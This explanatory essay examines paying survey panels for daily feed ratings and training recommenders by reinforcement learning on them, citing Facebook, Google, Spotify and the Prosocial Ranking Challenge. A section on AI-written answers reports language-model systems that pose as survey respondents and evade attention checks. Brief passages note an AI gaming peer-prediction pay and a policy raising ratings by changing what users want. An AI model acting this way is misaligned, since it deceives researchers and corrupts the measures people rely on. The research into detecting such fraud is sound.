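Suppose a platform changes its ranking and wants to know whether daily ratings improve. People's usual ratings differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, and each person's ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the platform asks 1,000 people before the change and another 1,000 afterwards, the standard error of the estimated change is

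$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(0.8^2 + 0.6^2)}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.045 \text{ stars}.$$

If it asks the same 1,000 people both times, their usual ratings cancel out, which leaves

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.027 \text{ stars}.$$

To do as well with different people each time, the platform would need almost 2,800 of them before and 2,800 after. (It would also need a control group with the old ranking, since a bad week in the news could lower everyone's ratings.)

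Panel members may also put up with longer questions. A one-tap survey can show that someone disliked a post, but a panel member can explain that they like the friend who posted it and are tired of the friend's politics. Facebook paid people to give this kind of explanation.

### Facebook's feed quality panel

In August 2014 Facebook began paying about 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to use their own News Feeds and report on them. By early 2015 the group had grown to 600 people across the United States, according to Beck's *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*. Members spent four hours a day at a desktop computer, scrolling, clicking, liking and commenting. They then answered eight questions about each story and wrote a paragraph on how they felt about it. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, admitted that this was expensive and slow.

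Facebook called the group its feed quality panel. Time reported in 2015 that a typical member rated 60 stories a day from 1 to 5 by how interesting they were. Members also put their feeds into the order they would have preferred, and Facebook calculated how far this differed from its own order. By late 2015 the panel had about 1,000 members in the United States, Indonesia and Brazil, as Adam Mosseri, then in charge of News Feed, said in Worth's *Algorithms and Values at Facebook*. (Accounts of its beginnings differ. A 2016 Slate article, which Carrigan quotes in *The Rise of Human Centred Data Science at Facebook*, has several hundred people in Knoxville from the start.)

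Mosseri told Slate that the aim was to find blind spots. For example, people sometimes loved a post but didn't click Like, share it or comment on it, so the algorithm had no sign that it mattered to them. Time magazine links two changes in 2015 to the panel and Facebook's other research with users. In April Facebook gave more priority to posts from close friends, and in June it began to consider how long people spent reading a post.

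Facebook can record reading time for everyone, so once answers from a small group had shown what other behavioural signals missed, it could use reading time to reduce the problem for all its users. But reading time can also mislead, because someone may spend a long time on a post that upsets them.

The panel seems to have guided Facebook's staff rather than trained its models directly. Engineers often discussed members' paragraphs at their weekly meetings. When Facebook changed the ranking, it checked whether the new order was closer to the one members preferred. Mosseri was talking about how Facebook evaluated changes when he said it tried to reduce the difference between the two orders over time, though his words could also describe a training target. None of these accounts mentions a model trained on the panel's ratings, or members getting better feeds than other users in return for their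 answers.

They also end in January 2016, so the panel's later history is unclear. Ten years later, Meta was training its Reels model on short answers from randomly chosen viewers. Facebook's panel is good evidence that a company can get detailed answers from the same people day after day and find those answers useful, but it did not test Stray's idea of training a recommender on them.

### Whose feeds the answers improve

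A platform could use each panel member's answers to improve that member's own feed. This is the simplest reading of Stray's proposal, and it makes the best use of having many answers from each person. But it helps only the people the platform pays, so a panel of 10,000 on a service with 100 million users would improve one feed in 10,000.

The platform could instead train a model on the panel's answers and use it for everyone. But the model would have to predict other users' answers from their behaviour, and the panel was supposed to remove the need for that.

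Suppose the platform wants to predict whether people will value a report on a famine. Among users whose records look the same, 60% will value it and 40% won't. With nothing else to go on, the best prediction for each of them is 0.6, and its average squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. In general, if $a$ is the answer and $x$ is everything in a user's records, no prediction $\hat a(x)$ can do better than

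$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x)\big].$$

A bigger panel can bring the model closer to this limit, but only more information about the individual can lower the limit. If earlier answers divided the same users into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of valuing the report and the other with a 30% chance, the error would fall to $(0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15$. A platform could divide panel members this way, but not people who have never answered anything.

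A panel can still improve the model for everyone else. It can supply answers from people who would normally ignore surveys, as the 400 LaunchCast listeners did for songs. With many answers from one person, a model can also learn which of two videos that person preferred, instead of which people tend to be satisfied. A panel could also provide the missing test of how accurately the platform predicts answers. If the predictions were already good, the platform would have little reason to keep paying the panel.

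### What 10,000 members would cost

If a platform paid 10,000 people 50 cents for one answer a day, it would spend

$$10{,}000 \times 365 \times \$0.50 = \$1{,}825{,}000$$

a year if nobody missed a day.

A platform would also have to recruit the panel's members. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or at least $43 per participant. More than 80% of that went to finding people rather than paying them for surveys. At $43 each, recruiting 10,000 members would cost about $430,000. If half of them left during the year, replacing them would add about $215,000. The platform should be able to recruit more cheaply, because it can send invitations in its own app and doesn't need anyone to install an extension.

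A large platform could easily afford this. Facebook's revenue in 2014 was $12.5 billion. But it couldn't have paid all of its nearly one billion daily users at this rate, since each would have cost $182.50 a year and Facebook was earning only about $13 per user.

The money would buy about 3.65 million answers a year, which a platform that already gets a million voluntary answers a day would collect in less than four days. The reason to pay a panel would be to get repeated answers from the same people, including people who normally stay silent, since the panel would add little to the total number of answers.

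The platform could also spend the same $1,825,000 on fewer people. Someone like a Knoxville panel member, paid $10 an hour for four hours a day, 250 days a year, would cost $10,000. The platform could hire 182 such people, who would rate about 2.7 million stories and explain their ratings. Their answers would reveal much more about each person's taste, but 182 people can't represent millions of users well. Which design is better depends partly on how many answers a system needs to learn the delayed effects of a feed.

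### Who joins, and who stays

People who join a panel for money may differ from those who don't. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge contacted more than 250,000 people to get its final sample, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Many of those left out were ineligible because the study's extension worked only in a desktop browser. Even among eligible people who said they were interested, about 60 of every 300 installed the extension, and about 30 finished the first survey and kept it installed, according to the project's midpoint update.

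The researchers suspect that people were confused about when they would get paid, and would explain this more clearly next time and send monthly updates. People kept leaving after the experiment started, and responses fell from 5,700 just before the election to 3,739 in January. The researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed, but could compare the two groups only on what they had recorded.

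A platform can reduce this problem by inviting users at random instead of accepting volunteers. It also has records of how people who refuse use the app, so it can give more weight to answers from panel members who use it in similar ways. This weighting has the same weakness as it does in ordinary surveys.

Randomly varying the payment could help with that. Suppose 20% of users accept an offer of 25 cents an answer and give their feeds 3.9 stars on average. Another randomly chosen group gets an offer of $1, and 40% accept, with an average of 3.7. If the extra money doesn't change how anyone answers, the additional 20% must have an average of 3.5, since

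$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.9 + 0.2 \times 3.5}{0.4} = 3.7.$$

The reluctant people are less satisfied than the eager ones, so the remaining 60% may be less satisfied still. To check whether the money itself affects answers, the platform could unexpectedly pay $1 to some of the people who had accepted 25 cents.

Higher pay won't necessarily make a panel more representative, because the same payment can be much less useful to some groups than to others. In the Texas trial, Spanish-speaking parents completed surveys more often but redeemed their gift cards less often.

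### What paid people do differently

Tapping an answer takes perhaps ten seconds, so 50 cents is generous, and some people will tap anything to get it. A standard remedy is an attention check, such as a question with the instruction to choose "disagree". On a panel with one question a day, a monthly check would take up about a thirtieth of the answers, or some $60,000 of the annual budget. The check would catch members who don't read the questions, but not those who read them and then choose 4 out of 5 without thinking. Removing everyone who always chooses 4 would also remove members who are content.

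Repeated questions can change even careful people's answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Members may get bored, learn which answer is least trouble, or start noticing things in their feeds because someone keeps asking about them. In the study of remote meetings, the share of high ratings rose the longer the survey stayed in use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge limited repetition by putting one question a week, chosen at random from five, in people's feeds.

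A platform can estimate the effect of repeated questions by adding new members throughout the year. Suppose that in June, people who joined in January give their feeds 3.9 stars on average, while new members give 3.6. Some of this difference may be due to unhappy members leaving. If the first ratings averaged 3.6 for everyone who joined in January, but 3.8 for those still there in June, departures explain 0.2 of the difference. The remaining 0.1 could be due to repeated questions, or to a real improvement if the platform has been using the members' answers to personalise their feeds.

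Payment can also change how members use the app. Facebook's panel members spent about four minutes on each story they rated. At the time, the average user looked at about 300 posts a day and Americans spent about 39 minutes a day on the site, or roughly eight seconds a post. After four minutes, a person may notice weaknesses in an article they would have missed while scrolling, or find merit in a post they would have skipped.

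The platform could avoid most of this by asking one short question after a normal session on the member's own phone. It should pay the same for "I didn't open the app today" as for any other answer, because otherwise it would be paying people to open the app. It could also compare members' behaviour before and after they joined with that of similar users who never got an invitation.

### Answers written by AI

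People paid to answer questions have a reason to let a machine answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a system that does this with a language model and a prompt of about 500 words. The system answers as an invented person of a certain age, education and income, keeps track of its earlier answers, and types with plausible pauses and mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Such checks were designed to catch inattentive people, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, and language models are very good at following instructions.

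Westwood showed that the fraud is possible, but not that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and mix up different risks. One member of the Rothschild team works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found chatbots were not yet a widespread problem. That study also had two authors from Prolific.

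Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that separated the two groups well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Across seven online survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

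The most effective test examined how people typed. Others used questions that AI answers suspiciously well, or hidden instructions that only a machine would read. One expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught. But the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while people took about eight minutes and earned $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tests regularly. *Just Be Human* (2026) instead checks whether the answers lack ordinary human biases.

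These results are only partly reassuring for a panel that answers with one tap. A tap leaves no typing to analyse and is very easy to fake. A script can choose 4 every evening without a language model. People can fake answers too. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes an international trade in filling out surveys for money, and says that many apparent bots are people abroad with poor English.

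Unlike survey companies, a platform can invite only accounts with years of ordinary use and pay each person for only one account. This makes it hard to run thousands of fake members, but it won't stop a real member from having an AI assistant answer the daily question. If the assistant guesses its owner's answer from the feed, the platform pays for a prediction it could have made itself.

Written explanations are at even greater risk. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. They may not all have used AI, but Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using it for such questions. A platform could interview some members by telephone or in person instead. An office like the one in Knoxville, where someone can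 see who is typing, would also work, but using Facebook there for four hours a day under supervision differs from how people normally use it.

### Paying for honest answers

Nobody can directly check whether a panel member liked a video, but economists have designed payments that reward honest answers by comparing them with other people's. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a member's pay depends on how well their answer predicts someone else's.

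Suppose two panel members have watched the same video. From earlier data, the platform knows that when one member likes a video, the other likes it 80% of the time. When one doesn't, the other still likes it 40% of the time. The platform turns the member's answer into a forecast $q$ of the other's answer, either 0.8 or 0.4, and pays in cents

$$60 - 50\,(o - q)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the other member says they liked the video and 0 if not.

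| Member's answer | Pay if the other liked it | Pay if the other didn't | Expected pay if the member really liked it | Expected pay if the member really didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Liked it" | 58 | 28 | **52** | 40 |
| "Didn't like it" | 42 | 52 | 44 | **48** |

If the other member answers honestly, a member earns eight cents more on average by also answering honestly, whatever they think of the video. The average payment is about 51 cents, so the scheme would hardly change the budget.

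The payment scheme does little to discourage laziness, though. Someone who says "liked it" every day without watching anything earns 48 cents on average, less than three cents below what an honest member earns. If every member did this, their answers would always match and each would earn 58 cents, more than they would earn by answering honestly.

The scheme can also penalise unusual tastes, which is a more serious problem for a recommender. Ana dislikes slapstick but knows that 80% of other members enjoy it. She can expect 44 cents if she honestly says she didn't like a slapstick video, and 52 cents if she lies. The calculation in the table assumed that her own dislike would lower her estimate of how many others liked the video, but it doesn't, because she knows her taste is unusual. The platform would be paying her to hide the information it needs to improve her feed. An AI that always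 gave the most popular opinion would earn more than Ana does for answering honestly.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the platform to know the probabilities in advance. Members answer the question and also estimate how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than members predicted. For example, if members expect 30% to say their time was badly spent and 40% do, those 40% get a bonus. This rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than people with different opinions do. But someone like Ana, who knows she is unusual, again has a reason to lie.

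Peer prediction also works much better for a question about one video than for Stray's daily question, because no two members see the same feed all day. The truth serum can handle a daily question, but it gives members a second task each time. For a panel meant to learn individual tastes, it is probably safer to pay a fixed amount for every answer, favourable or not, and to let members see that honest answers improve their own feeds.

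## Choosing content by reinforcement learning to improve later answers

Even if 10,000 paid panelists honestly rate their feeds every evening, the platform still has to turn those ratings into better feeds. It could simply add a predicted rating to its ranking formula. Premise 6 is the more ambitious claim that the platform could use reinforcement learning to find which content leads people to give better answers later, even if the benefit doesn't show on the same day.

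### A feed as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats recommendation as a series of steps. At step $t$ the user is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything relevant about them, such as their interests, their mood and what they have just watched. The platform can't observe most of this, so it works with a summary of the user's history. The action $a_t$ is the item or set of items the platform shows, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The platform then receives a reward $r_t$, and the user moves to a new state, which may depend on what they saw.

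Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If it is 0, only the next reward matters, as in ordinary ranking. If it is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. In Stray's proposal, a step could be one day, the action would be the whole day's feed, and the reward would be the user's answer that evening.

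For example, Dana loves chess videos but gets tired of them after a day of nothing else. The platform can show her only chess or a mix of topics.

| Dana's state | Feed | Answer tonight | State tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Only chess | 4.5 | Tired of chess |
| Fresh | Mixed | 4.2 | Fresh |
| Tired of chess | Only chess | 3.0 | Tired of chess |
| Tired of chess | Mixed | 3.5 | Fresh |

A system that picks the feed with the best predicted answer each day will alternate between the two feeds. Dana will answer 4.5 one day and 3.5 the next, for an average of 4.0. If she got the mixed feed every day, she would answer 4.2. With discounting, the mixed feed is the better choice on a fresh day when

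$$\frac{4.2}{1-\gamma} > \frac{4.5 + 3.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.43.

The short-sighted system predicts each day's answer perfectly and still makes the worse choice, so better predictions of today's answer wouldn't help. Engineers can reduce the problem with a rule that limits how many chess videos appear in a row, but they would have to guess the right limit. A policy could in principle learn how much variety suits Dana. (It could also learn to raise her answers by changing what she wants.)

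The Partnership on AI post that contains Stray's proposal also recommends choosing whole feeds instead of single items. Its example is a news ranker that fills all ten top places with articles about Trump because each gets a lot of engagement. A system can fix this without reinforcement learning by choosing the ten articles as a set, which doesn't require considering later feeds. Planning ahead only helps if today's feed changes how people respond to later ones.

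### Predicted satisfaction as a reward at Google

The most detailed public account of reinforcement learning with survey answers is *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, which Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025. The work dates back to at least 2021, when Xu, Badam and colleagues reported live experiments in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, so Google was apparently trying the idea at about the time Stray proposed it.

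With Google's 2% response rate, only one in several thousand engagement records came with a survey answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues first checked whether these answers, on a scale from one to five, showed anything the engagement records didn't. They used more than two million interactions for which they had both a rating and the share of the item the person had finished. Ratings were higher on average when people finished more of an item. But people who had finished the same share often gave quite different ratings, so completion alone was a poor guide to satisfaction. Other behaviour might have explained some of those differences.

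Because real answers were so rare, the researchers trained a network to fill in the missing ones by estimating the probability that a user would give an item four or five stars. The network shared a representation of users and items with the policy, which had far more training data, and the survey answers could not change this representation. Most answers were favourable, so a model could score well by predicting that everyone was satisfied with everything. The researchers therefore gave unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions of favourable and unfavourable answers.

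A version of the network given only the user's history and circumstances predicted answers as well as one given only information about the item and how long the user had spent on it. Combining the two worked better. The first version may have learned, in part, only which users tend to give high ratings.

#### How the policy learns

The policy is a network that turns a user's history into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for each item. The closer the match, the more likely the policy is to recommend the item. Training uses a method called REINFORCE, which changes the network in the direction

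$$\sum_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \, \tilde R_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The last factor, $\nabla \log \pi$, is the change to the network that would make the recommended item more likely in that state. The reward $\tilde R_t$ scales this change, so items followed by high rewards become more likely and others less likely.

The training data come from older policies, and the fraction corrects for this. Suppose the old policy, $\beta$, recommended a documentary to certain users 1% of the time, and the new one would recommend it 3% of the time. Each record of that recommendation then counts three times, because the new policy would produce three times as many of them. If the old policy never recommended the documentary, there are no records to reweight, and the new policy can only extrapolate from similar items.

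The researchers calculated the reward by multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction. At first they used the probability unchanged, which reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. They got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the probability was below 0.75. The table uses invented numbers, with minutes watched as engagement, to show why the cutoff can matter.

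| Item | Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Reward without cutoff | Reward with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.70 | 9.8 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Without the cutoff, item A would still get the highest reward because people watch it for so long, but the cutoff reduces its reward to zero. The cutoff may also treat people unequally. Someone who rarely gives more than three stars may have hardly any items above 0.75, so the policy would get almost no reward for serving that person well.

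#### What happened in the live test

The researchers changed only one of several systems that supplied candidates to Google's ranking model. For more than a month, they compared the changed system with a version that also used reinforcement learning but was rewarded only for engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement (estimated) | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfied engagement (estimated) | −0.93% |
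| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed items | −3.03% |

The first two measures combine real engagement with predicted answers, because real answers covered so few items. The predictions came from a separate model with a different design, so the policy wasn't evaluated on its own predictions. That model could still share the policy's biases if it also learned from voluntary answers. The other measures are more reassuring because they are based on likes, dislikes and dismissals that people actually gave, and the satisfaction network had not used these.

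The effects are small, but the researchers changed only one source of candidates and left the final ranking the same. A larger change might have had larger effects.

The test shows that adding predicted satisfaction to the reward helped, but not whether looking ahead did, because both versions used reinforcement learning. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third version with the same reward and $\gamma = 0$. They also don't report $\gamma$, so it's unclear how far ahead the system looked. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues got changes of similar size in survey answers with a model that didn't plan ahead, though results from such different platforms are hard to compare.

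Google's system also avoids the hardest parts of Stray's proposal. Its survey question is about one item, so the system can attach a predicted answer to each recommendation, whereas Stray's daily question would give it only one real answer for a whole day of recommendations. Google also multiplies satisfaction by engagement, so an hour that someone likes gets a higher reward than five minutes they like equally well. If the daily answer were the only reward, a short, satisfying visit would count for as much as an equally satisfying long one.

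### One answer after 100 items

A rating for a whole day doesn't show which items helped and which did harm. This is called the credit assignment problem. If a panel member sees 100 items in a day, REINFORCE starts by giving all of them the same credit. On any one day this is mostly wrong, since a wonderful video shown among 99 dull ones gets a mediocre reward. But over many days, wonderful videos appear on good days slightly more often than dull ones, and the errors tend to cancel out.

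How many days this takes depends on how much one item matters. If the day's rating is roughly the average of what the person thought of 100 items, replacing one item with another they like a full point more raises the rating by 0.01. Suppose the platform wants to test whether adding one item of a certain kind has an effect of that size, and ratings have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one point. The usual formula for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, gives

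$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 1^2}{0.01^2} = 160{,}000$$

person-days in each group. A panel of 1,000 people who answered every day would need 320 days to supply both groups. At 50 cents an answer, the platform would pay $160,000 to learn about one kind of item.

This calculation assumes that every answer comes from a different person. In fact, the same people answer repeatedly, which can help or hurt depending on how the platform runs the test. In the earlier panel example, people's usual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, and each person's ratings varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, giving a combined standard deviation of one star.

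| Design | Days with 1,000 members | Days with 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| All answers treated as independent | 320 | 32 |
| Each member switches between feeds at random every day | 115 | 12 |
| Each member keeps one feed, after an equally long period without the change | 460 | 46 |

Switching feeds daily gives fast results because the platform compares people with themselves. But it works only if the effect of a feed is gone by the next morning. Dana's boredom with chess lasts into the following day, so the platform would attribute part of it to whichever feed she got next. Such delayed effects are the reason for using reinforcement learning.

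To measure them, the platform has to keep people on the same feed for longer. It also needs ratings from before the change. Without those earlier ratings, running the test for more days would not remove chance differences in how the two groups usually rate. With 500 people in each group, those differences would typically be about 0.05 stars, five times the effect the platform is looking for. The third row of the table includes the earlier period.

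A platform can test many kinds of item in the same period if it varies each one independently. It could therefore learn a lot about average effects from the large panel within a couple of months, though some members would get worse feeds than usual during the experiments.

Effects on a single member are much harder to detect. If a member answers every day for a year and switches feeds at random, the platform can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 stars or more on their daily rating. That is 18 times the effect of one much better item. The platform might discover that Dana's days go better with less politics, but not that she would enjoy a particular kind of cooking video. To learn that, it would have to combine her answers with those of similar people, and the result would again be partly a prediction.

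A question about a single item avoids most of this problem. If the item is a full point better and answers vary by one point, the same formula requires 16 answers per group instead of 160,000. But an answer about the item can't show whether it kept someone up too late or whether they had now seen too many political videos.

The daily question is therefore better suited to choices that affect the whole feed, such as how much of it is political. If such a change moves daily ratings by 0.1 stars, 1,600 person-days in each group are enough to detect it. One platform at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues similarly recommended testing large ranking changes, and asking about a session as a middle ground between asking about single items and asking about broad attitudes.

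### Learning before the outcome is complete

Delayed effects also slow learning. To measure how a feed affects people's average answer over two months, a platform must wait two months, and by then much of the content will be out of date.

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to, which it measured by the number of days on which someone listened to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company stopped waiting for the full 60 days. A bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a system tries different options and learns which produce the highest reward, without modelling how each choice changes the user's state.

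Spotify already scored each show for each user by multiplying two predictions:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{discovers the show}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{days active in the next 60}].$$

The older system estimated the second part only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, so it gave every new show a standard value, whether its listeners came back every day or all gave up after one episode.

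The new system updates its estimate as listening data come in. It has learned from the complete records of older shows how listening in the first days relates to listening in later weeks. If many early listeners return to a new show on the second, third and fifth days, the system raises its estimate of listening in the remaining weeks. It also tracks how uncertain the estimate is, so a few enthusiastic listeners don't change the estimate much.

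Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in simulations based on real listening records for 200 shows. They measured how much each method lost by not always recommending the best show. A system that waited for complete results made little progress until day 60. Another system learned only from whether people came back the day after discovering a show. It got feedback quickly but kept choosing the wrong shows. The method that used all the partial records did almost as well as an imaginary system that could see the full 60 days immediately.

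This depended on good historical data. When the researchers replaced what the system had learned from older shows with uninformative starting values, it performed about as badly as the system that waited. A new panel would have the same problem in its first months, because the platform would not yet know which early signs predict later answers.

Spotify then ran a two-month test among hundreds of millions of users, on a row of recommendations that showed people only podcasts they had never played. The control group got the older 60-day system.

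| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Almost +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days active in the next 60 | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes in the next 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

These are very large effects for a ranking change. The new system recommended recent shows about as often as the old one did, but chose different ones and showed them to different people. Spotify has since used the method for podcast recommendations to all its users. The live system left out the part of the bandit that deliberately tries uncertain shows to learn more about them, and always ranked shows by their estimated scores.

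The test counted only listening that began with a click on one of these recommendations. Some of the extra listening may have replaced other podcasts or music, so total listening could have risen by less. Because the goal was listening rather than satisfaction, a show that people play every night out of habit would do very well.

The same method could still work for survey answers. If the goal is a panel member's average daily rating over 60 days, ten of the 60 ratings are available after ten days, and behaviour such as ending a session early or hiding posts might help predict the rest. For users outside the panel, the platform would have only their behaviour to predict from.

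The platform would have to choose these early signs carefully. With the same variation in ratings as before, a person's average rating over the first ten days would have a correlation of about 0.98 with their average over 60 days even if the new feed had no effect on anyone, because some people always give higher ratings than others. The platform needs early changes in ratings that predict later changes, and it can learn which ones do only from earlier experiments with different feeds.

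### How far ranking has moved people's answers

Even a very efficient learner can't improve the answers much if the feed has little effect on them. Platforms have found that most ranking changes hardly change people's overall satisfaction. Two platforms at the workshop used surveys of overall satisfaction to evaluate their products, and participants agreed that the effects were usually too small to detect reliably. Cunningham and colleagues add that only the largest platforms probably have enough users to measure them.

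Facebook's results are typical. In 2018 it reorganised its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest changes it has made. The number of people who reported the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. In large samples, the effects on whether people found their feeds satisfying or relevant were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey should have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations.

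Answers to narrower questions are easier to change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, though general well-being did not change. In another Instagram experiment, people reported bullying as often as before but described it as less severe. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very difficult to make people happier in general.

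Stray's daily question, about satisfaction with today's feed, should respond to ranking more than a question about satisfaction with life does, but less than one about a single video. The average can also hide larger effects, since a 1% change among all users might be a 10% change among a tenth of them. Several platforms had often seen effects differ by country, age or how much people used the product, while others thought such differences were rare.

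These results are discouraging for premise 6, but they don't refute it. Facebook gave everyone the same new ranking formula and checked whether satisfaction rose, rather than searching for the feed that would make each person most satisfied. A policy trained on daily answers might have larger effects, especially if people need opposite changes and the effects of a single formula cancel out in the average.

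#### Six months of different feeds

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested much larger changes to people's feeds, independently of the platforms. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned its participants to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same, and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
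- A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

The first two moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50. All five applied fixed rules and did not learn from anyone's answers, so the experiment tested how much a different feed changes what people say. It did not test reinforcement learning.

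| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (survey index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Experiences on the platforms (survey index) | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades.

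The index of experiences is closer to what Stray proposed to improve. It is based on whether people said that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. The answers got slightly worse, mostly because of the feed with added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers don't know why, but suggest that negative news may have upset people, and that the new posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow.

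The feed with added news also produced one of the two significant reductions in hostility (−0.044). The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones produced the other (−0.042), without significantly worsening people's experiences. Training a policy to reduce hostility between parties would have favored adding news, while training it to improve people's experiences would have favored leaving news out. The choice of survey question could therefore matter as much as the learning method.

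The study's closest equivalent to a daily survey was a set of weekly questions inside the feed. In one, people rated how much they agreed that reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. None of the five feeds had a significant effect on the answers to any question, possibly because few people responded. People also still saw their normal feeds on their phones, so a platform that changed those too could have a larger effect.

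#### The experiment with Meta

Stray has also tried to test something much closer to the original proposal. In March 2023, Stray and Hadfield announced in the WIRED article *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* that they had been working with Meta for two years. The collaboration included researchers from Toronto, Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and KAIST in South Korea. They planned to change Facebook's feed ranking for users who agreed to take part, so that it would respond to those users' feedback over several months.

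An experiment like this could have shown whether months of feedback from the same people improve their own feeds, which neither Google's test nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could show. But Meta and the researchers don't appear to have published any results, and it's unclear whether they finished the experiment.

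## High scores that do not mean satisfied users

Premise 7 is that better answers mean people are better served. This can fail if a system gets better answers by changing what people want. It can also fail when tastes stay the same, for example because predicted answers are too high or because people honestly approve of something that serves them badly.

These failures usually get worse the harder a system optimises a measure. Over-optimisation means doing this so hard that the measure rises while the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. But even without over-optimisation, it is normal for users' actual answers to fall somewhat short of predictions.

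### Disappointing but still better

One platform's predicted answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real ones. Suppose such a model gives a video a score 3.2 standard deviations above average, which puts it in the top 0.1%. Its real answers will, on average, be only

$$0.2 \times 3.2 = 0.64$$

standard deviations above average. Anyone who expected 3.2 will be disappointed, but the video is still clearly better than most. This is ordinary regression to the mean, which happens because the highest scores are partly due to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if a score is just true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Choosing more strictly then always helps, though less than the scores suggest.

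High scores can mislead when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose 10,000 new videos each satisfy half their viewers, and each has three survey answers. By luck alone, about 1,250 of them will have only satisfied answers. Ranking videos by the raw share of satisfied answers would put all 1,250 above a video that satisfied 950 of 1,000 people. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single lucky comparison can make many training methods choose a poor option, even with plenty of data about the good ones.

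The weighting formula for estimating one person's tastes also helps here. If the overall average is 50% and the noise ratio is 4, as in the cooking example, the formula lowers the estimate for the lucky videos from 100% to 71% and keeps the well-tested video at about 95%.

### When ranking finds the errors

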